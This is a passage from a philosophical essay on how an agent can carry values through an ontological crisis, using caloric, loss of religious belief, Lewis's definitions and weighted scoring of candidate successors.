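This matters for Yudkowsky's rule, which applies when X turns out to consist of Y. Suppose that in 1840 two neighbors want warm houses, but she calls what she wants heat and he calls it caloric. Physicists later tell her that heat consists of molecular motion and tell him that caloric doesn't exist. It would be silly for him to let his stove go out, since both houses are as warm as before. If he had valued the fluid for its own sake, he would have a harder problem. An agent therefore can't decide whether a value has lost its object just by checking which words scientists have kept.

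### Whether successors are there to be found

Philosophers of science still argue about caloric because it is relevant to whether a theory's success is evidence of its truth. Their dispute also matters for how confident an agent should be that a useful concept will have a successor if it is discredited.

*A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Larry Laudan, 1981) lists caloric among theories that were successful even though, as far as we can now tell, their central terms referred to nothing. Laudan also points out that the kinetic theories of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries failed, even though molecules exist. If he is right, a concept's usefulness is a poor guide to whether it refers to anything real, and an agent can't assume that the next theory will contain a counterpart to it. Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose terms refer, there are half a dozen successful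 ones whose terms mostly don't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* raises the question of where this ratio comes from, and cites the philosopher Moti Mizrahi's random sample of 40 theories, of which 72 percent were still accepted and 15 percent had been abandoned. Neither figure measures how often successors exist, because an abandoned theory can have one, as the bad-air theory of malaria did.

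Stathis Psillos, who defends the view that successful theories tend to be at least roughly true, replies to Laudan by separating the parts of a theory that contributed to its successes from the parts that didn't. He argues that the parts of the caloric theory that contributed survived, and that the claim that heat is a material substance was never one of them. Peter Vickers later suggested a sharper test, under which a hypothesis deserves no credit if it helped only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough. Laplace's work on the speed of sound fits this test well. The caloric fluid helped him only by implying that no heat escapes during a rapid compression, and that claim is still part of physics. Psillos's reading is encouraging for an agent because it suggests that whatever made a concept useful will probably turn up again in the next theory.

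The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that this is easy to say in hindsight. If we use present-day physics to decide both which parts of an old theory produced its successes and which parts were true, the two are bound to coincide. Psillos answers that people can identify the parts responsible for a theory's success without knowing the later theory. Einstein, for example, knew that Newton's law of attraction explained most of the drift in Mercury's orbit, so he made sure his own theory would recover that law.

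The history of caloric gives this answer only partial support. Long before Joule, Laplace and Lavoisier saw that much of their work on heat didn't depend on heat being a fluid. But a cautious physicist in 1830 would probably have kept the assumption that a gas's pressure and volume fix its total heat, since it had apparently explained the speed of sound. Joule's work later showed that this assumption was false. An agent in the middle of an ontological crisis likewise has to guess, before the new theory is finished, which part of its concept will last.

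In *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, Chang (2002) rejects Psillos's account of the history. He argues that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes, and that even when part of a theory survives, we can't infer that the part is true. The explanation of the iron bar seems to support him, because it relies on caloric particles repelling one another, and there are no such particles. If a concept worked because of features that nothing in the world has, looking for the part that worked may not lead an agent to a successor. A part that survives one change of theory could be lost in the next, and then the agent would have to rescue the value again.

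Votsis and Schurz think that a pattern of relations survives even in the case of the iron bar. In the old explanation, more caloric means more repulsion and so a larger volume. In the new one, more kinetic energy means more internal pressure and so, again, a larger volume. This gives an agent something to look for, but only if the value depends on the pattern. Any cause that makes the bar expand will satisfy someone who only wants it to expand, but not someone who cares what the cause is.

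The argument over caloric is still going on. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that ordinary standards of good history can settle it by showing which side better accounts for what Black and Lavoisier said about whether heat is material. People who value warmth don't need to wait for the result, because they want warm summers and hot baths, which any acceptable theory of heat has to explain. An agent whose value depends on a theory's unobserved mechanisms has no assurance that a later theory will keep them.

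## Deciding whether to rescue the feeling or the theory built on it

Suppose the man who asked for caloric in 1840 really did value the fluid. He had always liked warm rooms, and when he read that warm things contain caloric, he concluded that caloric is what makes a warm room good. When physicists tell him there is no such fluid, he could look for whatever most resembles it in the new physics. Yudkowsky suggests in the Arbital essay that this might be electricity, which was also thought to be a fluid. The man would then fill his house with charged batteries and let the stove go out, even though this would leave him cold.

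He may have judged the resemblance correctly. His mistake came earlier, when he chose what to find a successor for. The closest match to caloric is different from the closest match to what he liked about warm rooms, so a better standard of closeness won't help him until he decides which of the two he wants to rescue.

Yudkowsky advises the man to *rewind*. The man started with a feeling about warmth, acquired a false belief about its cause, and then built a moral theory on that belief. He should go back to the point just before the false belief, keep the feeling, and attach it to molecular motion. Then he can light the stove again. He would never have come to care about caloric if he had known the facts from the start, so he can drop that concern as an ordinary mistake without giving up warmth.

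### After the loss of God

Yudkowsky's real-life example is divine command theory, the view that goodness is whatever God wants. Suppose a woman who holds this view stops believing in God. She can despair over the gap this leaves. She can keep the theory and look for the closest substitute for God to issue the commands. Or she can give up the theory and work out what her feelings about kindness and cruelty amount to in a world without God.

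All three responses are consistent, as erasing and rebinding were for warmth, so Yudkowsky again appeals to what she would find attractive while still confused. He expects her to prefer both alternatives to despair, and to like rewinding best because it involves less stretching. A king, a bishop or a wise grandmother lacks most of what made God's wishes seem binding, so the theory has to stretch a long way to fit any of them. Her dislike of cruelty hardly has to stretch, because the people and animals it concerns still exist.

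Real people go through something like the despair. *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* (2025) reports interviews with teenagers who had lost their faith. They described fear and then mourning before they began to adapt. One said that the idea of going to hell for leaving the church had stuck, and was terrifying. That fear is also a feeling that survived the loss of the belief, but nobody would want to rescue it. It came from the theory, and a successful rewind would leave it behind.

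People have also tried to keep the theory that binding rules come from outside humanity, while replacing God as their source. *Existentialism is a Humanism* (Sartre, 1946) describes French professors who set out around 1880 to build a secular morality. They considered God a "useless and costly hypothesis", but they still wanted it to be obligatory to be honest, to bring up one's children and not to beat one's wife. So they placed these values in an "intelligible heaven", where they would exist whether or not God did. Sartre objects that the good can't exist in advance if there is no perfect mind to think it.

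The objection is weaker against someone who rewinds, because she doesn't claim that her rules exist anywhere except in what she cares about. Sartre would still not let her say that her feelings made the decision for her, because he thinks people are responsible for their passions.

### Aliens who cannot rewind

Yudkowsky also imagines aliens who grow up taking orders from a Hive Queen. They feel that she knows everything and that what she commands is right. Then they begin to suspect that she doesn't know everything.

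An alien in this position seems to have the same problem as the woman who lost God, but its trust in the Queen is innate, so it has no earlier moral feelings without her to go back to. It can give up on rightness, or it can stretch its concept of rightness. It might decide that a Queen's commands are valid if she knows a great deal, or it might help to build a Queen who knows as much as anyone could. Yudkowsky thinks the aliens would probably just ask the Queen what to do.

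So looking for the nearest thing to an all-knowing ruler is a poor idea for the woman and a reasonable one for the alien, because they came to their similar beliefs in different ways. Many people fall between the two. A man whose parents taught him to pray before he could read wasn't born believing in God, so in principle he could rewind to a time before he did, but he can't remember having moral feelings without God in them.

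### Alice and her atoms

In the last of these cases, the theory may be worth keeping. Alice believes in private property. Like most people, she has always had some sense of ownership and a feeling that effort deserves a reward. Her libertarian parents told her, correctly, that East Germany did worse economically than West Germany. Over the years she arrived at an explicit theory that ownership can change hands only by consent, and that anyone who breaks this rule deprives somebody of a just reward.

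Then Alice realizes that property consists of atoms, and that her body constantly exchanges oxygen and carbon dioxide with the publicly owned atmosphere. She wonders whether anyone can own an atom. She could conclude that nobody owns or deserves anything. She could go back to her feelings about ownership and reward and work out from scratch what to do with them. Or she could keep the theory and say that atoms can be private property, that the number of carbon atoms she owns goes up and down, and that she needn't track it with every breath.

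Yudkowsky doesn't think it's obvious that she should rewind. She never believed that objects carry tags naming their true owners, or that God handed out the world's property at the beginning of time. As far as she can tell, no false belief about the facts led her to the theory, so she can move all of it onto physics with its internal connections intact. The divine command theorist can't do this, because removing God leaves a gap in her theory.

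This suggests that someone who reached a theory through a mistake about the facts should go back to the feeling behind it, and that otherwise they may keep the theory. But this test detects only factual mistakes, so a theory can pass it and still rest on bad reasoning. What Alice's parents told her about Germany was true, but it is evidence about which system makes people richer. It doesn't show that taking things without consent is unjust.

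### Equality without souls

The test is also hard to apply. For example, many Christians have supported the belief that all people are moral equals by saying that God created human souls equal and loves them equally, and Yudkowsky thinks Christian theology was important in turning people against slavery. If there are no souls, it isn't clear whether the belief in equality counts as the product of a factual mistake.

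If the test is about how the belief spread through a society, the belief in equality may well fail. If it is about how each person came by the belief, a man who learned it in Sunday school fails and his neighbor who learned it from a union organizer passes, although they believe the same thing. It seems more sensible to look at what supports the belief now. The man who learned it in Sunday school should set aside the claim about souls and see whether his remaining reasons are good enough.

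According to *Towards a Secular Lockean Liberalism* (2009), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that John Locke's case for equality can't be separated from Locke's theology, and he doubts that people today can defend basic equality without some religious foundation. Locke did have an argument that doesn't mention souls. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *God, Locke and Equality* explains, he thought it self-evident that creatures of the same species with the same faculties should be equal, unless God has expressly set one above the rest. An atheist can use this argument without the exception. But the reviewer also points out that Locke contradicted himself in another book about whether humans form a natural species of this kind. People's faculties also plainly differ, since some people reason better or have more self-control than others.

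Waldron (2005) replied to two scholars who had tried to justify equality on purely secular grounds. A Commonweal reviewer of his later work noted that Waldron would rather not rely on faith, but makes the secular case look so difficult that he is nearly forced to. If Waldron is right, someone who stops believing in souls and follows the test strictly should also give up equality, or at least the theory of it.

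Few people would, and the rest aren't necessarily unreasonable. Most people who believe in equality are surer of it than of any argument for it. A woman who is angry when a customer treats a waiter as an inferior hasn't deduced her anger from the doctrine of souls. Her belief in equality has come to work like a feeling, so a rewind that removed the doctrine would leave the anger in place.

People can also fail to notice that a moral belief depends on a mistake. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) describes a typical experiment, in which people read that a waterworks shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals. They then read that there was no evidence against the company, but still agree that it should take responsibility. One reason, according to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, is that people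 make up their own explanations for what they hear and remember these after the original claim is retracted. In *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024), only 42 percent of participants held on to a belief after a retraction, and *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) found only mixed evidence that impressions of people persist in this way. Still, a believer who has spent thirty years explaining to herself why God forbids something may now have many explanations that don't involve God.

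### Three policies

An AI that rescued a person's values for them would have to decide which of the person's explicit moral theories to keep. Yudkowsky lists three policies that such a machine might follow:

1. Keep explicit theories unless that would take an enormous stretch.
2. Be skeptical of theories that the person reached by fragile reasoning, even if they would be easy to rescue.
3. Keep only the pretheoretic feelings, meaning those a person has before any theory, and work out everything else again from the facts.

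The machine would keep Alice's theory of property under the first policy. Under the third, it would discard the theory and start again from her feelings about owning and deserving. Under the second, the outcome depends on how well she reasoned.

One argument for keeping theories is that the rescue should leave most things looking the way they did before. Even if Alice has to rescue her notion of "should", that is no reason to throw away every belief she expressed with the word. Another argument is that the machine is supposed to help her. If it discards a theory she cherishes and can't show that the theory rests on a factual error, she probably won't feel helped.

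Yudkowsky also argues that much of what people value most in themselves is explicit theory. For example, people arrived at the principle that all sapient beings should have rights through a long history that included factual mistakes, and babies aren't born believing it. He thinks a machine that threw out the principle and started again from raw feeling would be as unlikely to produce something good as one that threw out human brains and reran natural selection to get new emotions.

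On the other side, people are very bad at constructing moral theories. Yudkowsky argues that most of today's explicit theories are incoherent, evil or both, and that people often choose a principle because it sounds like a cheer for their own group. A machine that tried to take all of these theories into account would never reach a coherent result. Incoherence is a more serious problem for a machine combining the wishes of billions of people than for one person trying to sort out her own. But the worry about evil applies to her too, because if her old outlook was cruel, she has much less reason to want the rescued one to resemble it.

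It may be impossible to choose a policy without seeing where each one leads. Rebuilding from feelings alone might produce selfish, rather angry people who never rediscover altruism. Keeping the theories might produce a mess of claims about who is going to hell and what is wrong with capitalism. Nobody has the computing power to find out, so Yudkowsky considers letting one person look at the results and report whether they are horrifying. But he points out that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified to learn how little the future would value a glorious death in battle, and this rule would have let their horror decide the matter. Whoever looks at the results will judge them partly by the theories being tested, which gives those theories an unfair advantage.

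Whether distrusting fragile reasoning is a sensible compromise depends heavily on what counts as fragile. Suppose reasoning is fragile if the person would have reached a different conclusion after a slightly different upbringing. Alice, for example, might well have rejected private property if her parents had been socialists. Most people's explicit morality would fail this standard, including the belief in equality, so the policy would leave them with only their feelings. A looser standard that counts only invalid arguments and false premises as fragile would let in a great deal of prejudice that people have never argued for.

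Feelings alone also leave a lot undecided. Sartre tells of a student during the war who wanted to join the Free French and avenge his brother, but also wanted to stay with his mother, who lived only for him. He felt both desires strongly. Sartre thought Christian doctrine, one theory the student might have turned to, was no help either, because the command to love his neighbor didn't specify whether that meant his mother or his comrades.

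### Feelings that began as theories

All three policies assume that people can tell their feelings from the theories they have built on them. Some psychological research supports this. In *Feeling and Thinking* (1980), Zajonc argued that people often like or dislike a thing before thinking much about it, and that these reactions may be fairly independent of the thinking. If so, there is a feeling from before the theory that a person can go back to.

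Friedrich Nietzsche's *Twilight of the Idols* (1889) contains an early attack on the idea that a moral feeling is independent of the theory built on it. He criticized George Eliot and other English writers who had given up the Christian God but held on all the more firmly to Christian morality. They said they knew good and evil by intuition and so didn't need God to guarantee morality. Nietzsche replied that Christianity had ruled England for so long that people had forgotten their intuitions came from it. He thought Christianity was a single system in which only God knows what is good for people, and that anyone who gives up God loses the right to Christian morality.

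Nietzsche exaggerated how tightly the system holds together. Thomas Aquinas, for example, thought that some acts are right whether or not God has made a law about them. But the claim about intuitions doesn't depend on this, and there is some evidence for it. *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) compared religious people, people who had left religion, and people who had never been religious, in studies of 312, 957 and 2,071 participants. It measured how much weight they gave to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Those who had left generally gave these values less weight than the religious did, but more than the never religious. *Faith still shapes morals and values*, an article in The Conversation by members of the research team, adds that people who leave religion come to resemble the never religious over time.

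These comparisons can't show that religion itself caused the difference, since people who leave a church may have had different families and friends from people who never belonged to one. People with no religious past care about kindness and fairness too, which counts somewhat against Nietzsche, though most of the participants had grown up in a country with a long Christian history.

Sherman and Kim (2002), in *Affective Perseverance*, tested the point more directly by giving people a feeling that rested entirely on a false belief. They taught 19 students the supposed meanings of 20 Chinese characters, half of them pleasant, such as "peace", and half unpleasant, such as "disease". Asked which character in a pair they liked better, the students picked the one with the pleasant meaning 73.7 percent of the time. The experimenters then told them that the meanings were wrong and taught them neutral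 ones, such as "calendar". The students learned these just as well, but they still picked the formerly pleasant character 59.6 percent of the time. With no preference the figure would be 50 percent, so about two fifths of the original preference remained after the correction.

The students might have doubted the correction, so a later study used the characters' true meanings and gave participants a book to check them in. The result was almost the same as in the earlier study, with the preference falling from 70.0 to 59.5 percent. The correction changed the feeling only when the new meanings had the opposite emotional charge.

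Before the experiment, these students had no feelings about the characters, so a proper rewind would return them to indifference. But a student who tried to rewind by dropping the false meaning and consulting his feelings would find a mild liking, and he couldn't tell by introspection that the false meaning had caused it. Moral convictions may behave differently from a slight preference for one character over another. But Sherman and Kim mention a more serious case, in which women whose mammograms had looked suspicious still worried about breast cancer after further tests had found none.

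A feeling that began in a false belief can still be worth keeping. The student would probably give up his liking if someone explained where it came from. But a woman who learned to hate slavery in a church she no longer believes in could hear the whole history of her hatred and still be glad to have it. She would also find it hard to set the hatred aside, since she has no earlier feelings about slavery to return to. Although she wasn't born with it, she is in practice in much the same position as the aliens with their Queen, so it is sensible for her to start from the feeling she has.

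## Judging which successor is nearest

An agent that knows what it wants to carry over, whether a feeling or a theory, still has to find the nearest thing to it in the new ontology. A new concept can be near the old one in several ways. It can fit what people used to say about the old object, or obey much the same laws. It can be what a person would have valued from the start if they had grown up knowing the facts. Or it can have the features that made the old object worth valuing. For everyday warmth, molecular motion is nearest by all four measures. In other cases, different measures pick out different successors, and the choice of measure determines what the agent goes on to value.

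### Fit with the old description

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), explains one method with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and Z took a lead pipe from X in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard these names, so all they know about X is what the detective tells them. If they then discover that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum, because "X" just meant the person who fits X's part in the story.

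Lewis thinks that words like "pain" work in the same way, even though nobody ever introduced them in a speech. To find out what pain is, one would:

1. Collect the statements about pain that everybody accepts, such as that injuries cause it, that people try to make it stop, and that toothache is a kind of it. Call the whole collection T(pain).
2. Replace the word "pain" with a variable. This gives T(*x*): injuries cause *x*, people try to make *x* stop, and toothache is a kind of *x*.
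3. Look for something that makes T(*x*) true. If a certain kind of nerve activity does, and nothing else does, then pain is that nerve activity.

The method also explains how people can talk sensibly about things that don't exist. Lewis's example, according to *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020), is phlogiston. We know what phlogiston would be if it existed, and we know that nothing fits that description.

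People's old beliefs are rarely all true, so Lewis does not require a perfect fit. If the detective said that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, nobody fits the story exactly, but Y is still Peacock. The name refers to whatever comes nearest to fitting, provided that it comes near enough and nothing else comes equally near. For pain and other mental states, Lewis suggests requiring only that most of the accepted statements be true.

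Suppose a child believes five things about Santa Claus: he leaves presents, eats the cookies, knows whether she has behaved, lives at the North Pole, and visits every house in one night. Anyone who fits at least three of these descriptions counts as Santa. Her mother counts because she fits the first three. People do sometimes tell a disappointed child that her mother is Santa, and for a child who wanted to please Santa, pleasing her mother is a reasonable substitute.

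Lewis doesn't say how near is near enough. This fits his view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, that an account of a vague concept should be vague too. But there must be some limit. As Daly and Liggins point out in *In Defence of Error Theory* (2010), nearly everyone agrees that astrology is simply false, so an argument that would save every concept must be flawed.

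An agent also can't always find successors one at a time. The description of pain mentions wanting it to stop, so what the agent picks as pain has to fit with what it picks as wanting. Lewis thinks the names of mental states either all refer to something or all fail to. According to Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality* (2004), Lewis later extended the idea to everything a person believes, so that the correct interpretation is roughly the one that comes closest to making the person's total theory true.

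Sometimes nothing could fit the whole description, because the accepted statements conflict. In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), by Michael Smith, Lewis and Mark Johnston, Smith lists three plausible claims about moral judgments. They are that judging an act to be right is a kind of belief, that anyone who makes the judgment has some motive to act on it, and that motives consist partly of desires. If no belief can guarantee a desire, as David Hume held, then nothing is quite what people take a moral judgment to be.

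Lewis, in his contribution to *Dispositional Theories of Value*, finds the same trouble with value itself. His best candidates for values are the things we would value under ideal conditions, which means when we imagine them as fully as possible. Valuing something, for Lewis, means wanting to want it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't crave them doesn't value them. Lewis admits that these candidates lack a kind of necessity many people expect of values. What we would want to want depends on human psychology, which could have been different, but people tend to think that real values couldn't have been different.

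Strictly speaking, then, nothing deserves the name "value". But Lewis thinks that, loosely speaking, the name can go to a candidate that deserves it imperfectly, and that ordinary speakers aren't fussy about the difference. He compares value to simultaneity. Einstein showed that whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on how the observer is moving, but people kept the word. One philosopher may announce that there are no values, while another calmly says that values aren't quite what we thought. Lewis attributes the difference mostly to temperament, and he prefers the calm response. Both philosophers have the same candidate in mind and agree about where it falls short, so the announcement alone gives nobody a reason to stop caring about anything.

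Counting statements can mislead, because most of them may have nothing to do with why the thing mattered. A man who has lost his wedding ring could list a hundred facts about it, including its weight, its color and the scratch on the inside. A jeweler's copy could match ninety-nine of them and still not be the ring his wife put on his finger at their wedding.

### Fit with the old laws

Scientists usually have laws involving an old concept, as well as a list of things people say about it, so they can check how many of those laws the new theory reproduces. The philosophers Paul Churchland and Clifford Hooker based an account of reduction on this comparison. They start from the new theory, add some simplifying assumptions, derive the closest counterpart of the old theory they can, and compare it with the original.

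If the two match closely and the assumptions are nearly true, the reduction is smooth, and people can usually identify the old objects with new ones. Light, for example, turned out to be electromagnetic radiation. If the match is poor, or depends on wildly false assumptions, the new theory replaces the old one and people stop believing in the old objects, as they did with witches when doctors found other explanations for illnesses. Most cases fall between smooth reduction and outright replacement. John Bickle, another philosopher, later tried to make this scale precise by representing each theory as a set of mathematical models and asking how much the new theory corrects the old one. Churchland thought that beliefs and desires might be near the replacement end, whereas Bickle expected our ordinary view of the mind to need a lot of revision but stay recognizable. De Blanc's translation between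 an agent's old and new models is related, but it matches the models' structure instead of their laws.

The caloric theory shows how the scale works. According to that theory, when a kilogram of water at 80 °C mixes with a kilogram at 20 °C, the cold water gains exactly the caloric that the hot water loses, so the mixture ends up at 50 °C. The modern theory gives the same answer, and so keeps the old law of mixing intact, if no energy escapes and nobody does any work on the water.

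If someone then stirs the mixture hard with a paddle, they might do 41,800 joules of work. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4,180 joules, so the two kilograms warm by 41,800 ÷ (2 × 4,180) = 5 degrees, to 55 °C. The old law still gives 50 °C, unless the stirring releases hidden caloric. The correction is zero without stirring and grows in proportion to the work. The caloric theory therefore belongs somewhere in the middle of the scale, even though physicists say flatly that caloric doesn't exist.

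This measure works better than counting statements for choosing between scientific theories, because laws have consequences that people can check. It is less reliable for values. Suppose a woman prays every night about her problems and notices that she feels calmer afterward and often wakes up with a solution. A psychologist attributes both effects to relaxation and sleep. The new account reproduces every regularity she has noticed, so by this measure a breathing exercise before bed would be an excellent successor to prayer. But the exercise would leave out what she valued about prayer, which was that someone was listening.

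A value's successor can also be easy to find when little of the discredited theory remains. Doctors once explained illness as an imbalance of four bodily fluids, and hardly any of that theory's laws survive. Yet patients who had wanted their fluids balanced so that they could get out of bed easily found a successor to that value.

### What you would value if you had always known

Yudkowsky measures nearness by how little tension a rescue leaves. According to Arbital, a good rescue reconciles people's built-in feelings with the facts as simply as possible. The nearest successor is whatever you would have come to value if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had ever suggested you should panic about it.

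The essay's example of the Sun passes this test easily. People used to think the Sun traveled around the Earth every day. When astronomers discovered that the Earth turns, someone could have argued that there was no Sun, since nothing matched the thing people had watched crossing the sky. Today children learn that the Sun is a glowing ball of gas that stays put while the Earth turns, and it doesn't occur to them to stop enjoying sunrises. Nearly everyone has had this upbringing, so nobody has to imagine it. The same is true of heat. Most people who like hot baths learned about molecules at school and never felt a conflict.

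The test is useful because it separates a discovery from the shock of making it. If the grandchildren of the despairing warmth-lovers aren't upset by the same facts, that is some evidence that the facts weren't the problem.

But a different upbringing changes what people want as well as what they believe. A girl who grows up beside a river that has been dead for fifty years may never miss the fish. She feels no tension because she never valued a living river. Her grandfather, who used to catch the fish, misses them badly, and he isn't confused about anything. The dead river isn't an adequate successor for him just because he would have been content with it if he had been born later.

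The widow from the earlier example has the same difficulty. If she had always known there are no ghosts, she would never have started waiting for her husband's visits. Realizing this may help her stop waiting, but she can't work out from it whether his letters or his old friends come closer to what she wanted.

The judgment also depends heavily on the details of the imagined upbringing. Yudkowsky specifies that nobody suggested you should panic, but one could equally specify that nobody suggested you should stay calm. Parents who taught their children the same physics could still raise a cheerful child or a gloomy one. Lewis's account avoids some of this problem because it defines value by what the actual person would want to want after fully imagining the thing. The grandfather, for example, can imagine both rivers very well, and he would still want the one with fish.

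### Fit with the reasons for valuing it

Arbital also discusses whether to bring lemonade to someone who asks for orange juice when there is none in the refrigerator. The answer depends on why they asked, even though lemonade, like orange juice, is a cold, sweet citrus drink. If they are thirsty, lemonade will do. If they are worried about scurvy, a vitamin tablet and a glass of water would be better, though lemonade is more like orange juice. If they are baking an orange cake, they need an orange, because lemonade would ruin it.

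To apply this measure, the agent lists its reasons for valuing the old object, checks which of them also apply to each candidate, and chooses the candidate to which the most important ones apply. In the earlier cases, an agent using this measure would reject the breathing exercise and the jeweler's copy of the ring.

Some values don't seem to rest on further reasons, such as the warmth-lovers' valuing of warmth for its own sake. The warmth-lovers can still imagine removing warmth's features one at a time and notice when they stop wanting what is left. They would probably still want warmth if it weren't a fluid, but they would lose interest if it existed only in their own nerves.

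People aren't always good at identifying their reasons, as the experiment with Chinese characters suggested. A man might sincerely say that he goes to church for the sermons, then discover after losing his faith that podcasts don't replace church and that he misses the singing.

For rescuing a value, this measure still seems the right one to put first, because the point is to go on caring about what one cared about. A candidate can match the old description and the old laws without having any of that. The other measures are useful mainly as evidence when it is unclear why one cared. A candidate that behaves almost exactly like the old object will usually have kept the features that mattered, including ones that nobody thought to list. For example, the man might have joined a choir sooner if he had looked for something as much like church as possible.

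### A worked example

The table below lists five statements that people might accept about warmth and shows which are true of each of the three candidates. The last three columns show the weight that three imaginary people give each statement. The weights are illustrative, and each person's add up to ten.

| Statement about warmth | Molecular motion | Electric charge | The feeling of warmth | Warmth-lover's weights | Caloric enthusiast's weights | Comfort-seeker's weights |
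|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough of it melts ice | yes | no | no | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It can be present where nobody feels it | yes | yes | no | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| More of it makes a cold person comfortable | yes | no | yes | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Its total amount never changes | no | yes | no | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Nobody who has plenty of it shivers | no | no | yes | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Molecular motion fails the last statement because people with a high fever often shiver. It fails the second-to-last because stirring water creates more molecular motion, whereas nobody has ever changed the total electric charge in the world.

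A candidate's score is the sum of the weights of the statements that are true of it. For the warmth-lover, molecular motion scores 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, while electric charge and the feeling of warmth score 4 each. For the caloric enthusiast, charge scores highest with 7, against 4 for motion and 2 for the feeling. For the comfort-seeker, the feeling scores highest with 8, against 5 for motion and 1 for charge. The three people agree on every fact in the table but end up with different successors.

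Giving every statement the same weight, as Lewis does, makes the result depend on how one divides up the statements, and there is no obviously correct way to do that. With the original five statements, molecular motion wins, since three are true of it and only two are true of each of its rivals. But if somebody splits "its total amount never changes" into "nothing can create it" and "nothing can destroy it", there are six statements and charge ties with motion at three each. Splitting the statement once more would put charge ahead.

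The yes-or-no answers also involve judgment. The amount of molecular motion in well-insulated water stays nearly constant as long as nobody stirs it, so one might give motion partial credit for the fourth statement. The caloric enthusiast gives that statement a weight of 5, so a credit of 0.6 would raise motion's score from 4 to 7, level with charge, and any more would put motion ahead.

The same arithmetic can measure fit with the description or fit with the reasons. The weights reflect how central each statement is to the word's meaning in the first case, and how much it matters to the person who values the thing in the second. "Bachelors are unmarried" has the maximum weight in the meaning of "bachelor", but a woman who enjoys a particular bachelor's company may not care at all whether he gets married.

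### When usage leaves the weights open

David Papineau argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996) that the way people use a word often doesn't settle how much weight each accepted statement about it should carry. He suggests that a word refers to whatever gets a reasonably high score on those statements, with the more definitional ones counting for more. But speakers have never decided exactly how definitional each statement is, or how high a score is needed.

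In a simpler version, Papineau sorts the statements into those that definitely belong to a word's definition, those that perhaps do, and those that definitely don't. For "atom", the first group might include the statements that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, that each element has its own kind of atom, and that atoms combine in simple whole-number ratios. The second group might include the statement that atoms have a nucleus.

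Usually this does no harm. Suppose only one kind of thing satisfies the definite statements, and it also satisfies the doubtful ones. Then "atom" refers to the same thing however people resolve the doubt, so they never need to resolve it. The warmth-lover's table works the same way. If the other weights are fixed and *w* is the weight of "its total amount never changes", molecular motion scores 8 and charge scores 3 + *w*, so motion wins as long as *w* is less than 5. Motion is therefore nearest if usage leaves *w* anywhere between 0 and 4, but if usage leaves it anywhere between 0 and 8, there is no fact about which candidate is nearest.

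New discoveries can turn harmless vagueness into the harmful kind. People used to assume that a straight line is the shortest path between two points, and also that straight lines obey Euclid's geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Nobody had to say whether the second assumption was part of the definition, because everyone thought that the shortest paths were Euclidean. Relativity implies that they often aren't. People could then say that physical space contains no straight lines, or that it contains straight lines that aren't Euclidean. Papineau thinks that nothing in the earlier use of the phrase made either answer correct, and that the only remedy was to decide how to use it from then on. (Other discoveries leave several things that fit the definite statements equally well, as happened with "gene".)

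Papineau doubts that there is a right way to make such decisions. Scientists once wrongly thought that caloric and electricity were both fluids, yet we say that electricity exists and caloric doesn't. He suspects that scientific politics explains the difference. Researchers who want to seem to be continuing a tradition keep its words, and those who want to break with it announce that its objects never existed.

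"Electricity" and "caloric" are less alike than he suggests. "Electricity" already named the power of rubbed amber to attract light objects before physicists began to explain it as a fluid, so the word could outlive the fluid theory, as "heat" could and "caloric" could not. But this difference doesn't help with "straight line", which was also an old, ordinary phrase, and whose users still had to make a choice.

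### Who sets the weights

One way to find out how much weight people already give a statement about something, Papineau suggests, is to ask what they would say if the statement turned out to be false. The statement is part of the definition if they would say that there was no such thing after all, but not if they would say that the thing exists and isn't as they had thought. If they don't know what they would say, usage doesn't settle whether the statement is part of the definition.

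In *Error theory and motivation*, the philosopher Richard Joyce uses translation to test whether a belief is essential to a concept. Suppose we met people who used a word much as chemists once used "phlogiston", but who rejected those chemists' firm belief that soot consists almost entirely of it. If we would refuse to translate their word as "phlogiston", the belief about soot is what Joyce calls non-negotiable. By this test, being a fluid isn't essential to warmth, because we would translate a foreign word as "warmth" if people used it for hot baths and sunny days, whatever they thought about fluids.

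Both tests reveal the weights that belong to a word, but an agent rescuing a value needs to ask whether it would still want the thing if the statement were false. A statement can be central to a word's meaning without affecting what the agent wants. The man who asked for caloric should agree that there is none, but he can still want his stove lit.

An agent can't learn from physics or linguistics which successor is nearest in the sense it needs, because what one would still want is a question about values. But the answer isn't arbitrary. If someone already has firm reasons for valuing warmth, the weights describe those reasons, and the person can get them wrong. A warmth-lover who mistakenly adopted the comfort-seeker's weights would end up taking a drug in a freezing house and lose what they cared about. But reasons, like definitions, are often vague, and where they are, setting the weights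 means adding something new to one's values.

This makes it possible to cheat. A landlord who has promised his tenants a warm building could decide that the important thing about warmth is that nobody shivers, and hand out sweaters instead of heating the building. An agent can cheat itself in the same way, by choosing weights that favor whichever successor is easiest to satisfy. One precaution is to set the weights before working out how the candidates score.

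The precaution can't be absolute, because people often learn what they care about by looking at the results. The comfort-seeker might see that the feeling of warmth came out nearest, imagine spending the winter drugged in an unheated house, and realize that the state of the house should have a weight above 1. Changing the weights at that point corrects a mistake. Philosophers do much the same when they adjust their principles and judgments until the two agree. Daly and Liggins describe this process as a search for the best balance between keeping old beliefs and having a theory that is consistent, simple and good at explaining things. They point out that the best balance may keep very few old beliefs, and that more than one theory may be equally well balanced.

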